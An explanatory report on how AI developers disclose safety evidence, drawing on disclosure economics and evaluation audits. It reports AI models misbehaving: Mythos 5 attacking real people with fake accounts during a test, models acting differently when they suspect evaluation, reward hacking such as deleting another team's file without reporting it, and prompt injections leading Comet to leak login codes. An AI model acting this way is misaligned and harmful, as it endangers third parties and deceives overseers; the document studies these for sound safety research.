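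A developer can fairly advertise that its new model makes fewer mistakes, as long as it doesn't imply the model is also less likely to leak emails from a user's inbox. Ren and colleagues recommend publishing how strongly each safety benchmark correlates with capability. Readers could then check whether a new model is safer than expected from its capability alone.

### Promises and claims that outsiders can't check

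In its safety framework, a company can commit to publishing safety evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scale for each criterion ran from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

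Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. But a company that adopted its peers' best provision for each criterion would have scored 54%, so most could do much better using provisions that already exist.

Scores for commitments to share evaluation results varied more widely, with a low of 0%. Anthropic scored 77% for promising summaries to the public and fuller information to its board and others. OpenAI and Microsoft scored 64%. Google DeepMind scored 43% for "aiming" to inform governments about certain dangerous models, but it did not commit to publishing the results.

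All 12 companies scored 0% on a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. A reader of a favourable outside report therefore can't infer from the framework that the company would have allowed an unfavourable one.

Vague wording also makes many promises hard to break. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. If a company promises only to keep risk "acceptable", outsiders have no number or scenario they can use to show that it failed.

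The scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies promised, regardless of whether they kept their promises or designed the process well. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A company with careful testing and a vague framework would score badly. The assessors' organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. The assessors disclose this connection. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that they had scored.

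In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at the evaluation organisation METR, argues that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about present risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. She is writing about the risk that humans lose control of AI. Researchers have no settled way to measure that risk, so plans to have auditors "verify" companies' safety claims seem premature to her. She thinks companies and investigators first need to produce much more concrete evidence.

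The same distinction applies to more ordinary risks. No test of Porter could refute the claim "We take payment security seriously," but a test could refute "On default settings, Porter pays without approval in fewer than one booking in 1,000."

METR could benefit from greater demand for investigations, so Cotra has a stake in the conclusion. But she would hold evaluators to the same rule and have them publish enough for outside scientists to disagree with them. She expects publication to help companies too, because competitors struggle to share details privately and mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents. She accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable. METR didn't publish its prompts or code with its report on the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

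### Models that suspect a test

Cotra also doubts some of the numbers that companies do publish. When a model scores well on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training improved its behaviour or taught it to do well on benchmarks.

*Fake Alignment*, a 2024 study, found an early sign of this in much simpler models. Models that gave safe answers to open-ended questions often did much worse on multiple-choice safety questions. The study suggests that they had learned the style of a safe open-ended answer, which didn't help when the format changed.

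Newer models can also recognise when a situation looks like a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

In the worst case, this could make a test almost useless. Suppose that an agent misbehaves in 20% of real tasks but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects one 96% of the time, evaluators will see misbehaviour in only 0.04 × 20%, or 0.8%, of their runs, a twenty-fifth of the real rate. The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, because a model can consider the possibility of a test without being convinced of it, or act the same either way. But a reader who sees only the 0.8% can't tell whether it understates the real rate.

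A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave badly. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking evaluations, an earlier model called Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people use. It targeted real people who had no part in the evaluation. It used fake accounts to press a developer to approve the code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

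In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

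Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model mentions a simulation. They advise against dismissing it on the grounds that the model knew nobody was at risk. The July incident supports this advice, because the model's targets there were real. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum reports that newer models did better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of the evaluation.

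A test can also miss problems because of when it is run. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it sells evaluations and wants access like an employee's, but the dates support it. A good result for the released version therefore gives a buyer little information about how the company controls its models before release.

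### What a reader needs to know about a test

More detailed test reports would make many of these problems easier to spot. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, reviewed 25 papers and interviewed ten experts to determine what such reports should contain. They want evaluators to justify their methods, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their results. They also want reports to include who ran the test, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work.

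They then scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (comprehensive) on each point. The average score was 0.86. Scores were highest for limitations (1.30) and what the evaluators tested (1.25), and lowest for access and resources (0.35) and the integrity of the process, such as conflicts of interest (0.15). No report stated what changes would make its results obsolete. Four documents from Google DeepMind averaged between 0.56 and 1.44, so the developer's name did not reliably predict how much a report would explain.

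These scores measure how thorough the reporting is. If a report said that nobody had reviewed it and explained why, it could get full marks for review, and readers would at least know how far to trust it.

Porter's developer might publish the following about a prompt injection test. The *Audit Cards* template doesn't include the rows on ordinary bookings and signs of suspicion, but the evidence on weak agents and test awareness suggests that readers need them.

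| Detail | Example for Porter |
|---|---|
| Version and settings | Version 3.2 with the tools, payments and approval rules that customers get by default |
| Testers | Two of the developer's engineers, who also built the defences |
| Method | 600 attempts using 30 attacks in emails and web pages, which the testers revised after failures |
| Definition of failure | Porter pays, or sends private data, because of a planted instruction |
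| Result | 18 failures (3%), of which 11 were payments |
| Ordinary bookings | Porter completed 68% of harmless tasks with the same defences on |
| Access and resources | Full access to Porter's instructions, ten working days |
| Conflicts of interest | The testers own shares in the company |
| Assumptions and limits | Real attackers would use similar methods; no attacks hidden in PDF invoices |
| Signs of suspicion | Porter's written reasoning mentioned a possible test in 40% of attempts |
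| Review | A colleague checked all 600 records; readers can report errors by email |
| Expiry | Any change to the model, tools or approval rules, or six months |

After reading this, the manager might reject Porter, allow it to search for hotels but not to pay, or ask for a test with PDF invoices. A badge reading "tested against prompt injection" would give her no basis for any of these decisions.

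The number of attempts matters even when an agent never fails. If the attempts are independent and representative of real attacks, *n* attempts without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 ÷ *n* at 95% confidence. The 129 scenarios in which attackers failed against Anthropic's own browser safeguards would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.3%. Real attackers can concentrate on whatever works best, so their success rate could be higher. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

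Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that thorough reporting takes time, which small organisations may not have. Porter's developer may be unable to run 3,000 attempts, but filling in the table for the 600 it ran would take little extra work.

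## What silence says about safety practice

The AI Agent Index found no internal safety results for 25 of its 30 agents, which leaves readers with no results to question and buyers to decide what the silence means. Economists have studied this problem since around 1980, usually with salesmen or polluters as their examples. In their simplest theory, sellers with good results publish them, so a seller that publishes nothing must have the worst product on the market.

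### The unravelling argument

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a salesman who knows more about a product than the buyer does. The salesman can hold back any fact but can't misstate one, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising. Economists call Milgrom's argument unravelling. He credits another economist, Sanford Grossman, with essentially the same argument, published in 1981.

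Suppose four developers, Ash, Birch, Cedar and Elm, sell similar agents. Each has measured what share of planted instructions its agent resists, and the scores are 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%. Buyers know the four scores but not which developer has which. They pay more for an agent they expect to score higher.

| Developers still silent | Score buyers expect from them | Who publishes next |
|---|---|---|
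| Ash, Birch, Cedar, Elm | 60% | Ash (90%) |
| Birch, Cedar, Elm | 50% | Birch (70%) |
| Cedar, Elm | 40% | Cedar (50%) |
| Elm | 30% | Nobody |

Ash publishes its score because buyers would otherwise assume it is an average developer. This lowers the average score among the developers that haven't published, which gives Birch more reason to publish, and then Cedar. Elm gains nothing by publishing, but by then buyers can work out its score.

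Milgrom proves this without the rounds. A seller can always publish its exact result, so it will stay silent only if buyers rate it at least as highly as that result would justify. This means buyers never underrate a silent seller. Buyers who understand the market are also right on average, so they can't overrate some sellers without underrating others. Since they underrate none, they must rate every seller correctly.

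Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism", and it applies to vague statements as well as silence. A buyer who hears that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard may conclude that it doesn't exceed it by much. Likewise, if a developer says its agent resists "more than half" of attacks, a sceptical buyer assumes a figure just above half.

He also studied a buyer who has time for only a few facts, which is closer to the position of someone reading a 190-page system card. The salesman presents as many of the most favourable facts as the buyer can take in, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the weakest fact presented. If a developer puts three test results on its product page, a careful reader will likewise assume that its other results are no better than the worst of those three.

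### Why silence survives

In practice, many sellers with decent products stay silent. The unravelling stops if publishing is expensive, if buyers can't tell whether the seller has any results, or if buyers don't assume the worst about sellers who stay silent.

*Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011), a paper on environmental publicity, credits Robert Verrecchia (1983) with showing that costs can prevent full disclosure. Suppose publishing a report costs each developer the equivalent of 15 points of its score. Ash and Birch still publish, but Cedar doesn't, because publishing would raise buyers' estimate of its score by only ten points, from 40% to 50%. Buyers then expect 40% from both Cedar and Elm, which is too low for Cedar and too high for Elm. If the cost were 25 points, Birch would stop publishing too.

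The expense of disclosure for AI developers is mostly staff time. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose regular reports on the models that AI companies use in their own research. They expect most of the expense to come at the start, and later reports to cost little for developers that already write model cards and run evaluations. Cost is therefore a poor excuse for a large laboratory, though a better one for a start-up that pays to use another company's model and has never written a model card.

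Doubt about whether results exist probably matters more for agents. Ronald Dye analysed this problem in 1985, and Lyon and Maxwell build on a later version by Hyun Song Shin. Suppose there are eight developers, two with each of the four scores, and only one of each pair has tested its agent. The four that haven't tested have nothing to publish, and their average score is 60%. If the tested developers with scores of 50% and 30% also publish nothing, buyers can't tell them apart from the untested ones. Buyers should then expect a score of (4 × 60 + 50 + 30) ÷ 6, or about 53%, from a silent developer. That is better than either of the withheld scores, so neither developer has a reason to publish.

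If buyers knew that nine out of ten developers had run the test, they would expect a result of only 39% from a silent one. Developers with 50% would then publish, and only those with 30% would still withhold their results. Silence therefore counts more heavily against a developer as testing becomes more common, even if no developer changes its behaviour. The Index's "none found" doesn't show whether a developer tested its agent.

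The remaining premise is that the audience treats silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in laboratory experiments. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to a second player, who then guessed it. The first player couldn't lie and earned more when the guess was high, while the second earned more when it was accurate. In theory, the first player should reveal every number except perhaps a 1, and the second should take silence to mean a 1.

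Players revealed high numbers but withheld low ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected the guessers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many guessers weren't suspicious enough of a blank, at least until they had received repeated feedback. For example, if players hide every 1 and 2, and the two are equally common, the best guess for a blank is 1.5. If guessers say 2.5 instead, a player with a 2 does better by hiding it.

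The office manager who is considering Porter, the invented travel agent, gets little of the feedback that helped players in the laboratory. She may buy such an agent once in several years and never learn what an unpublished test showed. She has more at stake than a player in a guessing game and can ask colleagues or a security specialist, so she may be warier. But developers have a reason to stay silent as long as they expect buyers to be trusting.

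### How much silence should change a buyer's mind

Since the premises hold only partly, silence is evidence of weak safety practice but not proof of it. Bayes' rule gives its strength:

chance of strong practice after silence = *p*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*)]

Here *p* is the chance of strong practice before the buyer looks for published results, *s* is the share of strong developers that publish and *w* is the share of weak developers that publish.

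Suppose 100 developers have strong safety practice and 100 have weak practice, so a developer chosen at random has a 50% chance of being strong. If 40 of the strong developers and 10 of the weak ones publish, 60 strong and 90 weak developers remain silent, and a silent developer has a 40% chance of being strong. If 90 strong developers publish instead, and still 10 weak ones, only 10 of the 100 silent developers are strong, and the chance falls to 10%.

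| Strong developers that publish | Weak developers that publish | Chance of strong practice after silence | Chance after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | 5% | 49% | 67% |

The bottom row might describe small start-ups, which seldom publish safety information, whether or not they are careful, so silence from one of them should barely change a buyer's view of its safety practice. A laboratory with a large evaluation staff belongs nearer the middle row, so a buyer should compare a silent developer with others of its size and type.

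These rates are invented, but the Index's totals limit how much a buyer can infer from silence. Suppose that 15 of its 30 agents come from developers with strong practice. Even if all five agents with published safety results are among those 15, the other ten are among the 25 without any, so a silent developer would still have a 40% chance of being strong. A more pessimistic buyer, who assumes that only ten of the 30 have strong practice, could go down to 20%, but most of that pessimism would come from the starting assumption. When so few developers publish, silence does little to distinguish strong practice from weak.

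Silence about other documents can be more revealing. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, though most risk management remains voluntary. Among the largest model developers, a missing framework now stands out, unlike a missing agent test, but it is still only evidence about whether the company has a plan.

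Several omissions together can also be weaker evidence than they appear. In the first row of the table, silence multiplies the odds of strong practice by two-thirds. If a developer left out five results and each omission counted in full, the chance of strong practice would fall from 50% to 12%. But one decision by a cautious legal department could explain all five omissions, and the buyer would then learn little more from five than from one. Omissions count separately only if the developer decided on each one separately, for example when it has published four results and left out the one on payments.

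### Good news, bad news and mixed news

So far each developer has had one result to publish or hide, but real developers have several and can publish only the flattering ones. Lyon and Maxwell define greenwash as this kind of selective disclosure, which leaves people with too favourable an image of a company. One of their examples is Royal Caribbean, which advertised the advanced wastewater treatment on its cruise ships. According to a 2003 list of greenwashers they quote, it had installed the system on only three of its 26 ships, the ones that sailed under Alaska's strict rules.

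Lyon and Maxwell built what they believe was the first economic model of greenwash. It concerns a company's environmental record and its share price, but their reasoning should apply wherever a seller can show half of a mixed record. Applied to an agent developer with two safety tests, one for prompt injection and one for unapproved payments, it works like this:

1. Each test goes well with a probability that everyone knows. This is the developer's reputation.
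2. The developer may or may not have learned each result by the time it has to report. Outsiders can't tell which results it has.
3. It can publish or withhold what it knows, but it can't lie.
4. If it publishes one good result and nothing else, an activist may investigate. If the investigation shows that the developer was hiding a bad result, the activist launches a damaging campaign.
5. Investors or customers value the developer by what it has published and by what they infer about the rest.

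Most cases are simple. A developer with only good results publishes them, and one with only bad results keeps quiet. Nobody punishes this silence, because the activist attacks hypocrisy rather than poor results. The hard case is a developer that knows of one good and one bad result.

Suppose a good result is worth 100 to the developer, a bad one is worth nothing, and the developer has a 50% chance of knowing each result. If it publishes the good result and hides the bad one, it loses 30 on average to campaigns against it. The model's equations then give these values for a developer with mixed news, with the best choice in bold.

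| Chance that each test goes well | Publish both | Publish only the good result | Publish neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | **100** | 90 | 22 |
| 60% | 100 | **113** | 86 |
| 75% | 100 | **130** | 120 |
| 95% | 100 | 165 | **175** |

At 20%, the developer publishes both results. People already expect it to fail, so it gains a lot from its one success and loses little by admitting the failure, which isn't worth the risk of hiding. At 60% or 75%, it publishes only the good result, because people will give it the benefit of the doubt about the missing one. The developer with the best reputation, at 95%, publishes nothing, because people already assume that both tests went well. A single good result would tell them little and might attract an investigator.

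Now suppose that activists raise the average penalty for hiding a bad result from 30 to 100. Developers with one good and one bad result stop publishing only the good one. The developer with a 60% chance of success now publishes both, as the activists hoped, but the one with a 75% chance publishes neither, so the public loses the good result it used to see. Lyon and Maxwell write that companies like this "clam up".

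This is also why disclosure doesn't rise steadily with performance. Better developers more often have purely good news, which they publish, but they are also more likely to keep quiet when their news is mixed. Across all cases, under the fiercer activists, the developer with a 60% chance of success publishes 0.72 results on average and the one with a 75% chance publishes 0.66. Ranking the two by how much they publish would therefore put the weaker developer first.

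How much a developer discloses depends heavily on how likely outsiders think it is to know its own results. When developers have an even chance of knowing each result, fierce activists silence those whose chance of success is above 67%. If developers had a 90% chance of knowing, the threshold would rise to 91%, and the developer with a 75% chance of success would publish both results. Lyon and Maxwell therefore favour policies that encourage companies to adopt systems for measuring their environmental impact. In their model, companies have no reason of their own to adopt such a system, since it makes ignorance a less believable excuse. An agent developer could similarly prefer not to commission a test that it might later have to explain.

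Some evidence fits the model. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, the major oil companies doubled, on average, the space that their annual reports gave to environmental issues. Only Exxon had to explain the accident to its shareholders. Lyon and Maxwell interpret the increase as companies with substantial environmental risks responding to greater scrutiny. Marquis and Toffel later found that more damaging companies disclosed less selectively, which also fits the model. Neither finding tests the model's prediction that well-regarded companies go silent under pressure.

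The activist in the model is also rather simple-minded, attacking half-truths and ignoring silence whatever the consequences. Lyon and Maxwell defend this as a fair description of how activists behave, and give the example of BP, which activists denounced at a 2002 summit for its green advertising while Exxon, then a loud sceptic about climate change, attracted less attention. Critics of AI developers could avoid this mistake by treating non-disclosure at least as severely as incomplete disclosure. Otherwise a developer with one good result and one bad one can easily escape criticism by withdrawing the good one.

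### Good practice kept quiet

The silent companies in Lyon and Maxwell's model either know nothing worth announcing or have something to hide. Greenhushing companies instead keep quiet about work they could be proud of. *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* attributes this to the risk of attracting attention. In its model, outsiders can't see how well a company manages its environmental and social risks. The more the company publicises, the more likely somebody is to examine it, and an examination can go badly even for a company that manages those risks well.

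Suppose an examination passes a well-run company 80% of the time and a badly run one 40% of the time. If people think a well-run company has a 35% chance of being well run, an examination will raise that to about 45% on average. If they already put the chance at 90%, an examination will raise it only to about 91% on average, and failing would cut it to 75%. A well-run company that already has a good reputation therefore has little to gain from a public examination, which also costs money.

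To test this, *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* compares what 1,512 large companies did internally with what they announced between 2003 and 2022. It measures internal work with 21 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a policy on employees' health and safety, and public communication with another 24. As companies did more internally, they announced more up to a point, then began to announce less. Companies without public controversies reached that point at a slightly lower level of internal work, which fits the idea that a clean reputation makes companies cautious.

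The decline is less certain than the rise. When the companies are sorted into ten groups by internal work, communication rises from each group to the next unless the calculation adjusts for what each company announced the year before. The turning point also varies between about 0.45 and 0.80 on a scale of 0 to 1, depending on the adjustments. Both measures come from one commercial database, where a company that hid its work completely could appear to have done none, so the most thorough greenhushers may be missing from the results.

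Perplexity's Comet is a clear example of an AI agent whose outside testing was hidden from the public. The Index listed no third-party testing of Comet because Trail of Bits' pre-launch work was still unpublished. Perplexity may have had an ordinary reason to wait, such as the time it took to fix the flaws. But a buyer who took the silence as proof that nobody outside the company had tested Comet would have been wrong.

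Greenhushing, or keeping quiet about good practices, makes silence weaker evidence of poor practice because a smaller share of developers with strong practices publish. This doesn't help the office manager much, since she bears the risk whether the silent developer is modest or negligent.

### Which reasons justify which silences

AI developers can also have good reasons to withhold information. Each reason protects some items and leaves others exposed.

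| Reason | What it can justify withholding | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers could study the safeguards | Working attacks, filter settings, flaws that engineers haven't fixed | Who tested the agent and how many attempts they made |
| Findings could help someone do great harm | Ways of drawing out a dangerous ability, and sometimes the result | Everyday failures, such as unapproved payments |
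| Rivals could copy the product | The agent's instructions, workflows and training data | How often the finished product fails |
| An admission could lead to lawsuits or penalties | Details of a disputed incident, for a time | Routine results and warnings that customers need |
| Rivals could speed up their own work | Capability results before release | Safety results for a product on sale |
| Another company owns the model | The model's design and training | Tests of the whole agent |

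Charnock, Moreno and colleagues distinguish methods that shape how a model behaves from safeguards that catch particular violations. A developer can usually describe how it shapes behavior without exposing a weakness, but a detailed account of a safeguard, such as how a monitoring system is set up, could show an attacker what to avoid. The researchers recommend redacted summaries for the public and full documents for trusted outsiders. OpenAI, for example, has publicly described how it monitors its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment.

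Attackers can use even a bare failure rate to identify which product is easiest to attack. But they can also find that out with little effort by trying, while an ordinary customer can't safely attack an agent that has access to her inbox. The case for withholding a failure rate is strongest in the weeks before engineers fix a serious flaw. That justifies delaying publication, and the developer can announce the delay.

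*Dangerous findings.* This reason can justify withholding even the result, because sometimes the result itself is dangerous. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) warns that news of a model's offensive abilities could encourage investment in new weapons or cyberattacks. It compares this to the early days of the nuclear bomb, when, by one account, the most important secret was that such a weapon could work at all. Sharing test questions can also be dangerous, because someone could train a model on them, and so can sharing techniques for getting a model to reveal what it can do. As a compromise for sharing results between developers, the paper suggests reporting only that a model has passed a certain threshold.

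They give another reason to keep some test questions private, unrelated to weapons. If the questions are public, developers can train models to pass them, by accident or on purpose, and a pass then means little. Keeping them secret makes the published score more trustworthy. But this is a reason to withhold the questions, not the score, so it doesn't apply to a company that publishes neither. Arguments about weapons don't justify withholding how often Porter books the wrong week, either.

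Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, take the worry about trade secrets seriously even when developers share information only with evaluators. An evaluator who works for several AI companies could accidentally carry know-how from one to another. With some kinds of access, an evaluator could work out a model's size from the probabilities it assigns to words. The paper points to protections that other industries routinely use, such as non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts that expire automatically, and on-site reading rooms for documents.

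These protections concern how a product works. The failure rate of a product on sale is hardly a trade secret, because any competitor can buy the product and measure it. A developer that withholds the failure rate as a secret is mostly hiding it from customers, who lack the engineers to measure it themselves.

A company may fear liability if an injured customer's lawyer quotes its test report in court. The fear is reasonable, but it is strongest for the results that matter most to customers, so it is a poor basis for deciding what to tell them. Companies also risk embarrassment. A confidential report avoids headlines, but a regulator who reads it may still find the company's practices inadequate. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues acknowledge that nothing fully removes this risk, but they argue that companies are better off finding weaknesses early.

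They also cite a warning from METR, an evaluation organisation, that companies may stop examining themselves closely if they must publish whatever they find. This is a serious objection to demanding every result, and it resembles the reluctance to measure in Lyon and Maxwell's model. It is a much weaker objection to asking whether a company has examined itself, because a company that had stopped would have to admit it.

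Shevlane and colleagues worry that results shared before release could alert competitors to a coming product, and that those competitors might then rush and skimp on safety. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues add that news of a company shifting computing power to its own research could have a similar effect. Both concerns are mainly about capability, so developers who acted on them consistently would publish safety results more readily than capability scores. The Index found the opposite, though the difference was only a few agents. Competition can also help, because a developer may improve its practice when it sees a rival publish something better.

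Porter uses another company's model, so Porter's developer can't explain how that company trained it and may not be able to tell whether a failure began in the model or in the developer's own software. The other company could also update the model and make last month's test results obsolete. But the developer can still test the finished product, date the result and repeat the test after an update.

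Except for a few tests for catastrophic abilities, none of the six reasons justifies hiding whether anyone has tested the agent, when they did it, on which version, and whether an outsider has seen the results. These facts take little effort to publish and reveal little to an attacker or a rival. Publishing them also lets buyers distinguish a developer that is withholding a bad result from one that never ran the test. If buyers knew that Elm had run its test, they could take its refusal to publish the score as a sign that the score was bad, much as Milgrom's sceptical buyer would.

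The office manager can write to Porter's developer now rather than wait for developers to change their habits. She should ask whether anyone has tested Porter, how many attempts the testers made, and, if the company won't share the result, why not. Suppose she found nothing on the website and so lowered her estimate of the probability of strong safety practice to 40%. Suppose also that 90% of strong developers would answer her letter properly, but only 10% of weak ones would. If the company refuses to answer, her estimate should fall to about 7%.

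## Do developers that disclose less have less safe agents?

If Porter's developer ignores the office manager's letter, she has reason to think less of its safety practice. How much less depends on how often careful and careless developers answer such questions, and the rates of 90% and 10% were only assumptions. Researchers could replace such assumptions with data by measuring how much developers disclose and how safe their agents are, then checking whether the two are correlated.

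### What a proper test needs

A proper test needs a disclosure score for each agent, fixed on a set date. Researchers could use the share of weight published, which favoured the invented agent Heron over its rival Wren. They also need a measure of safety that the developer didn't produce, with the same tasks and attacks for every agent. They couldn't use developers' own results, because they would have no way to score developers that published none.

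They would then estimate an equation such as this:

failure rate = *a* + *b* × disclosure + *c* × size + *d* × autonomy + *e* × public attention

The key number is *b*, which is negative if agents from more open developers fail less often than agents from otherwise similar developers. Without the other three terms, the researchers could find a false link between disclosure and safety or miss a real one. A large company can afford both a testing team and people to write up the results, so size alone could make disclosure and safety rise together. Autonomy could hide a link, because highly autonomous agents can do more damage and their developers also seem to publish more. Public attention pressures developers to publish, but it also attracts researchers who look for flaws.

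Researchers should score a developer's disclosure before testing the safety of its agents. Otherwise, a developer that published a long apology after an accident would count as both open and unsafe, even though the accident caused it to disclose more.

The small number of developers is another obstacle. The AI Agent Index covers 22, so a study of them would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between disclosure and safety only if it were about 0.57 or stronger. To have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, which would still be useful to a buyer, the study would need about 85 developers.

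Several public datasets supply parts of such a study. Staufer and colleagues recorded disclosure in the Index but did not test how any agent behaved. The Future of Life Institute grades companies with the help of an independent review panel, but openness counts towards the grade, so comparing the grades with disclosure would be partly circular. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* looks for public evidence of how companies respond to outside evaluations, which is closer to measuring safety practice. The security firm Gray Swan now runs the same tests on many models but doesn't score their developers' disclosure. Combining its results with the Index gives a rough version of the proper test.

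The measure of safety also has problems. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the science of outside evaluation and the evaluators' independence. Evaluators also measure different things. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to find out how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. That is a sensible measure of resistance to misuse, but the office manager couldn't use it to judge whether an agent will pay the wrong hotel.

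Researchers also have to separate how well a developer prevents failures from how much harm its agent causes. Suppose Heron makes 5 million bookings a year and fails badly in one of every 10,000, while Porter makes 100,000 and fails badly in one of every 1,000. Heron then has 500 bad failures a year and Porter has 100, even though Heron's failure rate is a tenth of Porter's. A regulator might reasonably worry more about Heron, but the office manager should still prefer it. A careful developer's agent can also cause more total harm without having more customers, if it is powerful enough to do more harm each time it fails.

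### Comet's flaws

Perplexity's browser Comet, for which the Index found no published safety evaluation, is the obvious example supporting a link. In August 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser, described how Comet could follow instructions in a comment on a web page when the user had asked only for a summary. In Brave's demonstration, Comet fetched a login code from the user's email and passed it to the attacker. Perplexity issued fixes, but Brave later wrote that they were incomplete.

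A published injection test might have warned customers about this. Perplexity had hired Trail of Bits to attack Comet before the launch, so the flaws don't show that it neglected testing. But the testing and repairs weren't enough, and a buyer couldn't have learned that from the public documents.

The evidence on Comet also lacks a comparison. To link its flaws to its developer's lack of disclosure, researchers would have to attack several browser agents equally hard and find that the better documented ones resisted more often. OpenAI published far more about its agents than Comet's developer did, yet OpenAI's own automated attacker still got the Atlas browser to send a resignation letter. Brave also had a commercial reason to examine a rival, and nobody has the same reason to examine a little-known product like Porter.

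### Gray Swan's tracker

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched a larger comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It contains reports on 78 models and results from 17 benchmarks, though not every model has a result on every benchmark. The company writes the tests, runs them on new releases and keeps the test items private. It also holds public competitions in which people try to break anonymous models, and uses their attacks in its tests. In a November competition, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of their attempts succeeded.

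The test most relevant to agents measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut to a good score without properly doing the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. The agent might tamper with the scoring program, cross a boundary, or reach the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. An AI travel agent could similarly cancel a colleague's hotel room to keep a trip within budget.

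The table sets the reported cheating rates beside what audits have found about six developers' disclosure.

| Developer | Disclosure | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety evaluations of ChatGPT Agent and Codex | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Anthropic | All eight kinds of safety information for Claude Code | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5), 14.1% (Opus 5) |
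| Google | Safety evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 8.0% to 19.5% (Gemini 4 models), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Z.ai | A safety framework, but no results of its own on agent security for GLM-5.2 | Between 16.6% and 44.1%, the range for four open-weight models |
| Moonshot AI | Information in one of eight safety fields | In the same range |
| xAI | No system card for Grok 4 at its release | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

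When the six developers are ranked by their best reported model, the three that publish most take the top three places. If disclosure and cheating were unrelated, this would happen one time in 20. When they are ranked by their worst reported model, Google falls to last place, and a result at least as favourable to those three would occur by chance seven times in 20. The disclosure records come from different audits and dates, and most are older than the models Gray Swan tested.

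Differences between models from the same developer complicate any simple link between disclosure and safety. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as its best Gemini 4 model, a difference that the company's general approach to disclosure can hardly explain. Rates among Anthropic's models varied more than threefold. A buyer who knew only the developer's name could therefore make a bad choice.

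Developers rank differently depending on the hazard tested. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of a TechCrunch report, gives the chance that at least one of 15 different prompt injection attacks succeeds. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, at 2.3%, with the Claude models close behind the top two. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was at 64.7% and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL at 94.3%. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, that would be about 0.16% per attack for Argon and 17% for Nemotron. Moonshot does badly on both tests, which is consistent with a link between disclosing less and being less safe. But OpenAI comes first on one test and Google on the other, so researchers studying that link would have to choose their measure of safety before seeing the results.

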